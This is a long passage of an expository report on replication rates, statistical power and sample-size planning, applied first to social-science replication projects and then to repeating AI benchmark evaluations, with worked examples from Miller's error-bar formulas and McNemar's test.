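Vu and Faridani conclude from the model's accuracy that factors such as p-hacking are not needed to explain low replication rates. This conclusion is reasonable for economics, with the caveat about sample size, but too strong for psychology, where Vu's test rejected the hypothesis that power calculations explain the whole gap. The later calibration test pools all three fields, so it can miss a poor fit in one of them.

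### Different settings, and the largest replication project

A replication can also fail because the effect is different in the new setting. The participants may come from another country, or the materials may be out of date. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team replicating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on why the original effect occurred.

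Variation between settings would lower replication rates even if it were equally likely to strengthen or weaken an effect. Original studies are more likely to reach significance in settings where the effect happens to be strong, and a replication elsewhere will then tend to find a weaker one. This is the winner's curse again, with luck in the choice of setting rather than in the sample. Vu's model excludes such variation. As with p-hacking, Vu replies that the model fits economics and social science without it, and that it may explain part of the shortfall in psychology that the model doesn't account for.

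Tyner and colleagues' project, the largest of these replication efforts, offers some further evidence. It covered 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, in fields from business to sociology. The replication rate was 55% when every claim was weighted equally and 49% when every paper was.

Unlike the reports of the three earlier projects, Tyner and colleagues' report gives no single sample-size rule in its main text or methods. Each team designed its own replication, and an editor and outside reviewers checked the design in advance. The teams replicated 146 of the claims using existing data, where the size of the available dataset limits the sample. Tyner and colleagues instead report the resulting power. The median replication had 99.6% power to detect the original effect, but 14% of replications had less than 75%. A replication with 90% power to detect an effect about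 70% as large as the original would match that median, so a typical replication was slightly larger than the first stage of the social science project required.

Even the 99.6% figure is power against the original estimate, and the replications found much smaller effects, with a median correlation of 0.10 compared with 0.25 in the original studies. If a true effect is 40% of the original estimate, a replication with 99.6% power against that estimate has realised power of only about 45%. This is close to the observed replication rate partly by coincidence, since the medians combine strong effects with negligible ones. But the calculation shows that a project can have nearly perfect power on paper and still be too small to reliably detect many of the effects it tests.

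Low power is a weaker explanation for the 24 of 274 claims (8.8%) whose replications were statistically significant with the opposite pattern to the original. If an original finding has the right sign and the true effect is the same in both studies, noise produces a significant reversal at most 2.5% of the time. Some originals will have had the wrong sign, but Vu estimates that only about 5% of significant findings in psychology do. Even if every replication of those were significant, the two sources together would produce reversals for less than 8% of claims, although the uncertainty around the observed 8.8% extends down to 6%. Some of the reversals probably come from real differences between the settings or mistakes in one of the two studies, which a larger sample would not have fixed.

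## What it means to repeat an AI evaluation

A psychologist who replicates an experiment recruits new people. An AI evaluation has no participants, so a team repeating one has to decide what else to replace. It could collect new answers to the same questions, find new questions, or retrain the models, and each choice tests a different claim.

### Three kinds of repeat

In a *same-question rerun*, a team tests the same models again on the same benchmark questions. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model may solve a problem once and fail it the next time. Only this randomness varies in a rerun, so it tests whether one model really scores higher than another on those questions.

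In a *new-question repeat*, the team tests the same models on new questions of the same kind. Because the questions change as well as the answers, the repeat tests a claim about the models' skill.

In a *retrained repeat*, the team trains and tests a new model using the same method but a different random seed. The seed is the number that sets a computer's random choices. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), for example, it determines the order of the training data and some of the parameters' starting values, while the data and the training recipe stay the same. This repeat tests whether the method works or one training run was lucky.

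| Repeat | What the team draws afresh | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Same-question rerun | Answers | This model scores higher on this test |
| New-question repeat | Questions and answers | This model is better at this kind of task |
| Retrained repeat | Training run and answers | This training method gives higher scores on this test |

To test whether a method improves skill in general, a team needs new training runs and new questions together.

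Papers that propose a training method often have evidence only about the specific models that were trained. *CodeLift* (2026), which introduces a way of training coding models, reports main results from one training run per method, with eight attempts at each problem. Its confidence intervals account for the choice of problems but, as the paper acknowledges, not for variation between training runs. They can support a claim that one trained model is better than another, but they don't show whether the method would do better again if training were repeated with a new seed.

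Social scientists make similar distinctions. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) calls a claim computationally reproducible if the original data and procedure give the same result, robust if the claim survives other reasonable analyses of the same data, and replicable if it holds in new data. Re-marking a model's saved answers would be a computational reproduction. Repeating an evaluation with new questions is the closest equivalent of a psychology replication, while rerunning it with the same questions is more like calling the original participants back for a second session.

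The true effect can differ between the three kinds of repeat. For a same-question rerun, it is the difference that would appear with unlimited answers to the existing questions. For a new-question repeat, it is the difference that would appear with unlimited questions, and for a retrained repeat, with unlimited training runs.

### Noise from questions and noise from answers

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a way to separate the first two sources of noise. Suppose a model could answer one question thousands of times. Its average mark would be its expected score on that question, and any single mark is that expected score plus random variation. If a benchmark has *n* questions and the model answers each one *K* times, the variance of its overall score is

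(variance of expected scores across questions + average answer variance / *K*) / *n*.

The first term arises because a different set of questions would have given a different average, and the second because the model's answers to the same question vary. Adding questions shrinks both terms, but collecting more answers to each question shrinks only the second.

The formula for the gain of one model over another has the same form. The standard error of the difference is

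√((*ω*² + *σ*²_A / *K* + *σ*²_B / *K*) / *n*),

where *ω*² is the variance across questions of the difference between the two models' expected scores, and *σ*²_A and *σ*²_B are their average answer variances. If the same questions are hard for both models, most of the variation in difficulty cancels out and *ω*² is small.

Miller works through a case with 198 questions, which is the size of GPQA Diamond, a widely used set of graduate-level science questions. The question-level variance of the difference is 1/9, the answer variance is 1/6 for each model, and each model answers each question once. The standard error is then

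√((1/9 + 1/6 + 1/6) / 198) ≈ 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points.

These inputs are illustrative. The 1/6 comes from assuming that a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Miller also assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' expected scores, but that would make the question-level variance 1/12 rather than 1/9, which requires a correlation of 1/3. The mistake makes little difference here, since using 1/12 would give a standard error of 4.6 points.

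The table shows the effect of having the models answer each question more times. The total from the two sources is the square root of the sum of their squares, so it is less than their sum.

| Answers per question | Noise from answers | Noise from the choice of questions | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 points | 2.4 points | 4.7 points |
| 10 | 1.3 points | 2.4 points | 2.7 points |
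| 100 | 0.4 points | 2.4 points | 2.4 points |

With 100 answers per question, a rerun on the same questions would give almost the same gain every time, but the uncertainty about new questions would still be 2.4 points. Suppose two models are equally good at this kind of question, but one happens to be 4 points better on these 198. About 9% of benchmarks this size would show a gap at least that large by chance. Nearly every rerun with 100 answers per question would find a gap between 3 and 5 points, so other laboratories could easily reproduce it. The gap would still be due to which questions the benchmark happens to contain, and only testing the models on new questions could show that.

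### How large the two kinds of noise are in practice

In Miller's example, most of the noise in a single run comes from variation in the answers. Zhou, Wen and colleagues found the opposite on a real benchmark in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026). They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode and collected five answers to each problem. On average, a model's five answers all passed or all failed on about 80% of the problems. For the typical model, the variance between questions was about three times the answer variance. Under Miller's assumption of evenly spread difficulty, it would be half the answer variance.

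The two claims therefore need very different error bars. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the 95% confidence interval was 4.1 points wide for its score on these 99 problems and 18.2 points wide for its score on problems of this kind. Treating all 495 answers as independent would give an interval 8.6 points wide, which is too wide for the first claim and too narrow for the second. Unlimited reruns would narrow the typical model's interval for new problems by only 14% compared with a single run. When Zhou and colleagues compared adjacent models on their leaderboard, allowing for the choice of problems, they couldn't tell which was better in 12 of 15 cases.

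These proportions depend on the setup. Zhou and colleagues used a low temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, and a higher one would probably have produced more answer noise. Comparisons between models are also more precise when the models agree on more questions. Miller's inputs imply that two models with similar scores disagree on about 44% of questions in a single run, compared with 10% in the example from Card and colleagues. With 10% disagreement, the standard error for 198 questions would be about 2.2 points instead of 4.7. The 4.7-point figure therefore overstates the uncertainty for two versions of the same model, which tend to fail on the same questions.

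At temperature 0, a model nearly always picks its most likely next word, so its answers can be almost identical between runs. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models interpret images and video, reports three runs of one model at this setting, with a standard deviation below 0.5 points on each of the five tasks measured. On a task with only 163 questions, the standard deviation was 0.3 points, but the standard error from the choice of questions was about 3.9 points. The paper warns against using the rerun figures to judge whether two models differ.

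Setting the temperature to 0 makes reruns agree, but it doesn't necessarily make the score a better measure of skill. Miller gives an example with true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0 the model always gives its likelier answer, so it is either always right or always wrong on each question. The variance between answers to the same question falls from 1/6 to zero, but the variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run is unchanged, and collecting more answers to each question can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also change the expected score, so Miller advises against doing it just to reduce noise.

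*ReasonBENCH* (2025) reports that scores varied between runs even at temperature 0, and that most companies offering models over the internet either don't let users fix the random seed or don't keep results identical when their infrastructure changes. Agents, which take many steps to finish a task, can vary a lot between runs. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points across 60,000 attempts. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, report that repeated evaluations often vary more than a simple model of independent right-or-wrong answers predicts, especially for agents. In those cases, the usual formula makes a rerun look more reliable than it is.

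The normal approximation behind these standard errors also works less well on small benchmarks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) advise against relying on it with fewer than a few hundred questions, as in a 198-question test, because the error bars tend to be too small.

Miller's formula has no term for variation between training runs because it treats the models as fixed. If a method's score has a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, comparing one run each of two such methods adds noise with a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 points, however many questions the models answer. The actual amount varies widely. Training noise was about twice the question-sampling error in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, but only 0.3 points over three runs in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026).

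### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, from *generalised accuracy*, its performance on all the similar questions that the benchmark might have included. Rerunning an evaluation on the same questions estimates benchmark accuracy again, while repeating it with new questions estimates generalised accuracy again.

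They compared ways of calculating benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy, using simulations and results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). The simplest method averages the marks and divides their standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, explains that this gives valid intervals for generalised accuracy but overly wide ones for benchmark accuracy, because it counts differences in difficulty between questions as noise. A second method separates the variation between questions from the variation between repeated answers, giving valid intervals for both.

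The third method, a generalised linear mixed model, is a regression in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty. It treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population. When its assumptions held, the method gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy with narrower intervals. The extra precision comes from those assumptions, which evaluators can partly check against the data.

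Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. The regression also showed that tasks with the same average score can have different kinds of noise. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other with logical arguments to check for validity. On the table task, the models' results were more consistent when a question was repeated but varied more between questions. With the same number of questions in each task, a rerun would therefore tend to change scores more on the logic task, while replacing the questions would tend to change them more on the table task.

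### The benchmark as a fixed yardstick

A natural objection is that a benchmark is a fixed test, not a sample of questions. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, everyone uses the same ones, and nobody plans to replace them. On this view, it makes no sense to worry about chance in which questions were selected or to ask how much statistical power the benchmark has.

Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, argues that a benchmark's fixed set of questions is the proper target when someone reports performance on a published benchmark, compares two models on the same problems, or audits a complete collection such as a bank of exam questions. A repeat would use the same questions, so differences in their difficulty are not sampling noise. In Ye's extreme case, a model always solves half the problems and never solves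 the other half. Its score is exactly 50% on every run, so an error bar that allows for different problems would be misleading.

Power still applies to these claims because a model's answers to the same question vary. Suppose one model is truly 5 points better on the 198 questions in Miller's example. With one answer per question, the variation in answers gives a standard error of 4.1 points, so the comparison has only about a 23% chance of finding a significant difference in the right direction. With 100 answers per question, it is almost certain to find one. For a claim about skill, a true gain of 5 points with 100 answers per question gives power of only about 55%, because the result also depends on which questions were chosen. A power figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator says which claim it is for.

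The objection fails for most claims people want to make with benchmarks. *Validity*, a chapter of a Stanford text on AI measurement, points out that people almost never care about the particular questions and report a score because they expect it to generalise. Ye accepts this too, and notes that questions such as whether a type of training narrows the range of problems a model can solve usually concern a wider population. If a new model's advantage on GPQA Diamond disappeared on 198 other, equally good questions, that would undermine a developer's claim that the model is better at science, but not the narrower claim that it scores higher on GPQA Diamond.

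A better version of the objection is that nobody drew the questions at random, so the wider population is imaginary. Zhou and colleagues admit that their own test was not a random sample. It used the 100 most recent freely available problems at the time (they later dropped one). But the lack of random sampling is a poor reason to leave the choice of questions out of the error bar, because if the questions are unusual, a score could misstate the skill of interest by more than random sampling would suggest.

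Some benchmarks have a well-defined population of questions. A computer program generates the questions in *DERELAB* (2026), a test of reasoning about rules with exceptions, so a team can draw as many new sets as it likes. Eight models each answered 20 independently drawn sets, and about 95% of the variation in accuracy came from stable differences between the models and test conditions. This new-question repeat succeeded, but it mostly shows that large differences persist. The remaining noise could still hide a gain of 1 or 2 points between similar models.

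In other cases, new questions have changed the results a great deal. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA*, used a language model to turn existing mathematics problems into programs that produce variants with new numbers and wording but the same underlying calculation. On variants of 30 problems from a 2024 American competition, the average accuracy of 16 models fell from 84.5% to 70.3%. It barely changed on easy school problems or on a hard set that had circulated less widely. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models were familiar with the competition problems. The 16 results aren't independent, because all the models faced the same variants, but variants written by two other language models produced similar drops. Rerunning the original 30 problems would have confirmed the original score, even though that score was a poor guide to how well the models could do the same mathematics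 with different numbers and wording.

Repeating an evaluation with new questions can also give an unclear result if there are too few of them. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) compares nine models on old puzzles and on 56 posted after the models' training data ended. Every model did worse on the new puzzles, by 6 to 24 points, but the standard error of each drop was about 8 points, and only the three largest drops were more than twice that. Good unseen questions are scarce, so one response is to keep some secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme, announced in July 2026, in which NIST tests models on datasets that developers can't see.

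### Changes that are not sampling noise

Many repeats also change the test itself. *AllSummedUp* (2025) cites experiments in which an extra space or line break in a prompt radically changed a model's output. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that rewording benchmark questions changed models' scores but mostly preserved their rankings. Scoring rules also affect results. In the LeetCode study, 7.3% of the answers failed because the program ran too slowly, so a longer time limit could have raised the scores even with the same models. A company may also update a model without renaming it, so a team rerunning an evaluation may unknowingly test a different model.

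A larger sample reduces sampling noise, but it doesn't remove the effect of a new prompt or time limit. A team that repeats an evaluation with a different prompt is estimating a different true effect, and more data only make that estimate more precise. Psychologists have the same difficulty when they update old materials, such as those from a 2009 study that used President Obama as a stimulus.

A change that moves both models' scores by the same amount leaves the difference between them unchanged, but many changes affect one model more than another. Zhou and colleagues left two systems out of their combined figures partly because the limit on answer length had changed partway through the benchmark. If a repeat raised that limit for only one model, it could create or erase a gain, and no significance test would show that the new limit was the cause.

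Whether a new prompt makes the repeat a different experiment depends on the claim. If a developer says a model is better with one specified prompt, a repeat has to use that prompt. If the claim is meant to hold however users phrase their requests, the evaluation should sample many wordings of each question and average over them. An evaluation that used a single wording can't show how much the gain depends on that wording, even with thousands of questions.

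## How benchmark comparisons are sized, and whether they make the same error

Replications planned with the common power rule are usually too small because their size depends on a noisy estimate. A benchmark comparison can make the same error only if someone uses an observed gain to calculate how many questions it needs. Many AI evaluations are run without this calculation, on whatever questions the benchmark contains.

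### Miller's sample-size formula

For two models that answer the same questions, Miller gives the number of questions needed as

*n* = (*z*_α/2 + *z*_β)² × (*ω*² + *σ*²_A / *K*_A + *σ*²_B / *K*_B) / *δ*².

The terms are:

- *δ* is the true gain that the comparison should be able to detect.
- *z*_α/2 is the significance threshold in standard errors, which is 1.96 at the 5% level.
- *z*_β is the extra distance beyond the threshold that gives the chosen power. It is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%.
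- *ω*², *σ*²_A and *σ*²_B are the question-level and answer variances from Miller's standard-error formula, and *K*_A and *K*_B are the numbers of answers the models give to each question.

The second bracket, divided by *n*, is the squared standard error of the gain, so the formula gives the number of questions at which *δ* is 2.80 standard errors from zero (for 80% power) or 3.24 (for 90%). The common power rule uses the same condition, with the original estimate in place of *δ*. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many questions.

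In Miller's first example, an evaluator wants 80% power to detect a gain of 3 points. The question-level variance is 1/9 and there is no answer noise, so

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1/9) / 0.03² ≈ 969.

Miller concludes that new benchmarks should contain at least 1,000 questions. This is too few for most evaluations, because the example leaves out answer noise. An evaluator can remove that noise from some multiple-choice tests by recording the probability a model assigns to the correct option. A model that has to write out its reasoning gives a sampled answer instead. With one such answer per question and the answer variance of 1/6 from Miller's other example, the requirement rises to about 3,900 questions. (With the corrected question-level variance of 1/12, the 969 would fall to 727.)

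If the number of questions is already fixed, an evaluator can rearrange the formula to find the minimum detectable effect:

*δ* = (*z*_α/2 + *z*_β) × √((*ω*² + *σ*²_A / *K*_A + *σ*²_B / *K*_B) / *n*).

For the 198-question benchmark in the previous section, Miller gives a minimum detectable effect of 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. Unlimited answers per question would reduce it only to 6.6 points.

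The minimum detectable effect is larger than the smallest significant estimate. With one answer per question, an estimated gain of 9.3 points is just large enough to be significant, but a true gain of that size would produce a significant result only half the time.

### Paired comparisons and McNemar's test

Miller's formula assumes a paired comparison, in which both models answer the same questions and the evaluator averages the differences between their scores on each one, so that shared difficulty cancels out. In the 500-question example from Card and colleagues, the standard error of the gain is 1.4 points with pairing. It would be 3.0 points if each model answered a separate set of 500 questions, and matching the paired precision would take more than four times as many questions.

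When answers are either right or wrong, the standard test for paired data is McNemar's test, which uses only the questions on which the models disagree. Suppose the new model alone is right on *b* questions and the old model alone is right on *c*. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a fair coin toss. The test statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*),

and the result is significant at the 5% level if this exceeds 3.84, which is 1.96 squared.

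In the same example, the new model alone is right on 6% of questions and the old one alone on 4%, so the typical counts are 30 and 20. The statistic is 10² / 50 = 2, which isn't significant. To reach significance, the 50 disagreements would have to split at least 32 to 18, which is a measured gain of 2.8 points when the true gain is 2.

When disagreements are few, an exact version of the test uses coin-toss probabilities directly. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes a one-sided exact test for checking whether a model has lost accuracy after engineers altered it to run more cheaply.

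The exact test can have very little power when few pairs produce a disagreement. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing whether models treat groups fairly, calculates that nine disagreements give 80% power only if the true split is at least 91 to 9. It increased the number of prompt pairs in its test of one-sided refusals from 30 to 50 because 30 could detect only flagrant bias. Even with 50 pairs, the test can reliably detect a 3-to-1 split only if models respond differently to the two prompts in about 30 of them.

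The number of questions a comparison needs depends on how often the models disagree, which isn't obvious from a benchmark's difficulty. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between language models and compressed versions of them that need less memory. The typical disagreement rate was 14.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 4.8% on the harder GPQA. Detecting a gain of a given size would therefore take nearly three times as many questions on MMLU. Models can also disagree even when their scores are identical, as they did in 128 of the 145 comparisons with tied scores, where the two models got different questions right.

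### Where the assumed gain comes from

An evaluator can estimate the variances in Miller's formula from earlier results, but still has to choose *δ*. That choice determines whether the plan repeats the error Vu describes.

| Source of the assumed gain | Same error as the common power rule? |
|---|---|
| A gap observed in a pilot study or a paper | Yes |
| Typical gains in past publications | Yes, mainly because published gains are exaggerated |
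| The smallest effect that matters | No |
| No calculation, because the benchmark's makers fixed its size | No, but power may still be low |

If researchers size a new evaluation from an observed gap or an average of published gains, it will be too small when that estimate is too high. They choose the smallest effect that matters by deciding which differences are worth detecting, so noise in an earlier result can't inflate it. A fixed benchmark size doesn't depend on any estimate of the gain.

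### Planning around an observed gap

Suppose one model truly scores 5 points higher than another, and a team compares them on 198 questions with one answer per question. The standard error of the difference is 4.7 points, so the comparison has about 18% power. Statistically significant estimates that favour the better model average 11.9 points, more than twice the true difference.

A second team then writes new questions of the same kind to check the result. It takes 11.9 points as the true gain, aims for 90% power, and calculates

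*n* = 3.242² × (4/9) / 0.1187² ≈ 332,

where 4/9 is the total variance of the difference on one question. The repeat has about 28% power. To have 90% power against the true gain of 5 points, the team needed about 1,870 questions.

The calculation uses the average significant estimate. Averaged over all the significant estimates that a first team might get, realised power is about 30%.

The table shows how the result changes if both teams collect ten answers to each question.

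| | One answer per question | Ten answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the first team's estimate | 4.7 points | 2.7 points |
| Original power | 18% | 46% |
| Average significant estimate | 11.9 points | 7.3 points |
| Questions the second team plans for 90% power | 332 | 282 |
| Realised power | 28% | 60% |
| Questions needed for 90% power | 1,870 | 610 |

More answers make the first estimate more accurate, so the second team plans better, but its repeat still has much less power than intended. A second team that skipped the calculation and wrote another 198 questions would run a smaller repeat, with only 18% power in the one-answer case. The main danger of the flawed calculation is that the team will think it has 90% power and take a failed repeat as strong evidence against the original gain.

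Some recent AI papers do plan this way. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) examines tests of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. A pilot with 100 items found a gap of 8.8 points for the model GLM-5.3, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.5 to 19.1. Treating 8.8 points as the true gap, the paper projected that about 400 items would give 80% power. The full run found a gap of 7.4 points. If that is the true gap, 400 items would have given about 65% power, but the full run used 1,000, so the projection did not leave it underpowered.

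For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another model in the same paper, the pilot gap was 3.8 points and the projected sample size was about 1,800 items. The larger run used only 300 items and found a gap of 6.0 points, with a p-value of 0.046. If the pilot estimate was right, a run of that size had roughly a 25% chance of reaching significance, and could do so only by finding a gap of at least 5.9 points. A repeat planned to detect a 6-point gap could easily be too small.

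Neither pilot result was significant, so a significance filter didn't inflate them. But the two models in the larger runs had the biggest pilot gaps, and choosing the most promising pilots similarly inflates estimates. Even without selection, planning around noisy estimates lowers average power.

An observed gap can also be smaller than the true one. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a study of how stored memories change in meaning between models, found a difference of 0.009 on its scale using 172 items, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.014 to 0.033. It estimates that detecting a difference of that size would take 10 to 15 times as many items. But if the true difference were 0.033, the original 172 items would already give about 80% power, and if it were zero, no number of items would be enough. The paper rightly calls its calculation illustrative.

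A team can leave some margin in its sample size in case the pilot overstated the effect. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) chose a sample size with 93% to 97% power to detect its pilot effect. If the true effect were three quarters as large, power would still be roughly 73% to 82%. How much margin is enough depends on how much the pilot overstated the effect.

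### Power calculated after the fact

Card and colleagues warn against the related practice of calculating a study's power from its own result. This adds no information, because the answer depends only on the p-value. A p-value of exactly 0.05 always gives a calculated power of about 50%, and a p-value of 0.005 always gives about 80%.

Recent papers still report retrospective power. *Capable but Careless* (2026), which tests whether AI agents that operate computers disclose private information inappropriately, reports values above 99.7% for each of its four main comparisons. Those figures show only that the observed differences were many standard errors from zero. The paper also reports minimum detectable effects, which are more useful because they don't depend on the observed differences. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), which introduces a measure of whether a rewritten legal sentence keeps its meaning,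 used Card and colleagues' script to calculate power of 33% for its output sample.

Retrospective power affects a repeat if someone uses it to choose the sample size, which amounts to applying the common power rule. A team that reads "99.7% power" may decide that the original sample was larger than necessary and use fewer questions.

### Planning around past published gains

If no pilot is available, a planner can base the assumed gain on how much new models usually improve on old ones. Card and colleagues suggested this in 2020, among other methods. They collected 57 claims of improvement from 14 papers that used GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and fitted a regression to predict the size of a gain from the task and the previous best model's accuracy. The regression explained 69% of the variation in the claimed gains.

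Averaging over many claims removes much of the noise but not the exaggeration. A result entered the dataset only if its authors had put the number in bold and claimed to have beaten the previous best, so models that were just as good but unlucky on the test questions were less likely to appear. For SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, Card and colleagues used only leaderboard entries that were significant improvements on earlier ones, which is the selection that causes the winner's curse.

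The regression accounts for the fact that accurate models have less room to improve, which is one reason past gains may be too optimistic. On the paraphrase test MRPC, for example, the average claimed gain was 0.63 points, but the regression predicted a gain of only 0.03 points over the best model at the time. The regression does not correct for selection, however. Card and colleagues discuss exaggeration at length elsewhere and advise scepticism about significant gains on small tests, but one of their planning methods relies on gains that are likely to be exaggerated.

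Their other main method uses the gap between two models on validation data, a separate set of questions that developers use while building a model. They checked it on SQuAD 2.0 by comparing each of 143 submissions with the best earlier one. Validation and test gaps had a correlation of 0.99. For 19 submissions, the validation results implied at least 80% power on the test questions, and 14 of these (74%) were significantly better on the test. That is fairly close to the predicted rate, which suggests that planning around an observed gap can work when the gap is precise. But with only 19 cases, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 49% to 91%.

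### Planning around the smallest effect that matters

A planner can avoid the problem by deciding in advance which differences are worth detecting. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argued that a benchmark should be large enough to detect any "qualitatively relevant" difference between two models. They suggested that an improvement from 80% to 81% might be a reasonable minimum, and detecting it would usually take a few thousand questions.

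The size of improvement that matters can change as models get better. A rise from 98% to 98.1% removes one error in 20, just as a rise from 80% to 81% does. Detecting the smaller rise would plausibly take about 10 times as many questions. Bowman and Dahl say about 100 times, which would be true if the models disagreed equally often in both cases, but two models that are both about 98% accurate can disagree on at most about 4% of questions.

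With this approach, a pilot is still useful for estimating noise. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a plan for comparing how efficiently models work in different languages, registers its smallest effects of interest in advance. Its pilot will estimate how often paired results disagree and how strongly they depend on each other. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which tests whether AI agents persuade, deceive or coerce one another, takes its variances from a pilot and reports that it can detect effects of 2 to 3 points in its main estimates. A pilot, especially a small one, can also give a wrong estimate of the variance. But researchers don't decide to run a study because of the variance, so that estimate is less prone to selection.

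Avoiding the error doesn't guarantee high power. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) describes studies of the software that surrounds a language model and processes its answers. The planners used the pilot's disagreement rate of 32.5% but not its accuracy figures. With 527 test questions, the standard error was at most 2.5 points. After correction for multiple hypotheses, one main test had planned power of 52% under one assumed effect and essentially zero under another. The planners knew before running the study that it was small for its purpose.

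The main difficulty is deciding which effects matter. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends using enough cases to detect a clinically important difference, but notes that researchers are still working out acceptable thresholds for many measures.

Claims that two models are equally good need such a threshold even more, because no finite test can show that a difference is exactly zero. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original, and none set a numerical tolerance in advance. Ten included no number, and six included only a measured result.

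Singh also calculates that showing two equally good models are within 2 points of each other, with 80% power, would take 2,164 questions on MMLU and 749 on GPQA. These numbers are too low, because an equivalence test has to rule out a difference of 2 points in either direction and Singh's formula accounts for the chance of failing in only one. They give about 60% power, and reaching 80% would take about 3,000 questions on MMLU and 1,040 on GPQA. So a plan can fall well short of its intended power even when it doesn't use an observed effect.

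### Using whatever questions the benchmark has

*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) describes sample-size planning as rare in the evaluation of language software, where researchers usually inherit a benchmark's size from its dataset. No survey appears to have counted how many recent AI papers calculate a sample size in advance. The closest evidence is an audit in *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) of papers that use one language model to judge the answers of others. Of 227 papers that compared systems this way (a table caption gives the number of papers as 92), about 46% reported any measure of uncertainty, and about 20% reported whether the evaluation was run more than once. Researchers who report no uncertainty probably seldom plan for a particular level of power, but the audit didn't check this.

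Most benchmark comparisons, then, have no intended power to fall short of. A second team that reruns the same questions, or writes an equal number of new ones, hasn't made Vu's planning error, but its repeat can still fail because the original comparison had low power. If both evaluations have the same number of questions and the same noise, they have the same power, however large the first estimate was.

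### Questions that come in groups

A team can choose a sensible effect size and still overestimate the power of its comparison by ignoring that some questions are related. Reading-comprehension benchmarks often include several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Ten such questions therefore give less information than ten questions about different passages, and the usual standard error, which treats all questions as independent, is too small.

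Miller calculated standard errors for real models with and without allowing for these groups. The largest difference was on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the groups made the standard error 3.05 times larger, so DROP estimates a score about as precisely as 1,030 independent questions would.

These ratios apply to one model's score. The table shows what would happen if they also held for the difference between two models, and a team planned for 80% power while ignoring the groups. The last column assumes that the team also ignores the groups in its analysis.

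| Benchmark | What questions in a group share | Increase in standard error | Realised power | False-positive rate if the analysis also ignores groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H | A reading passage | 1.10 times | 72% | 7% |
| MGSM | The same maths problem in different languages | 1.88 times | 32% | 30% |
| DROP | A reading passage | 3.05 times | 15% | 52% |

With DROP's ratio, a team that analysed its results correctly would have only 15% power instead of 80%. A team that also ignored the groups in its analysis would get a significant result about half the time even if the models were equally good. The effect on a comparison could be smaller, because the errors partly cancel when both models misunderstand the same passage. Miller doesn't report ratios for real differences between models, but gives a version of the sample-size formula that allows for groups.

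Researchers sometimes account for grouped responses in their analysis but not when they choose the sample size. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) studied how readily models side with users. It calculated that 796 responses per condition were needed to detect a rise from 50% to 57% with 80% power, assuming that the responses were independent. But the study collected repeated responses to some of the same prompts. The paper acknowledges that the calculation was approximate, and its analysis groups the responses by prompt. The study also used 1,000 different prompts in each set, which gave it some margin.

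A shared judge creates a similar problem. Anand found that judges differ in which systems they favour, and that having the same judge score more answers doesn't average those preferences out. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks, the smallest significant difference between two systems fell only from 0.63 to 0.54 points on a five-point scale when the number of questions rose from 30 to 80. This matters for a claim that one system is better in general, but not for a claim that a particular judge gives it higher scores, because that judge's preferences are then part of what the evaluation is measuring.

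### How much power published comparisons have

Card and colleagues used their regressions to estimate the smallest gain over the best model of May 2020 that each GLUE test could detect with 80% power. On the three smallest tests, the average published gain was well below that minimum.

| Test | Questions | Minimum detectable effect | Average claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
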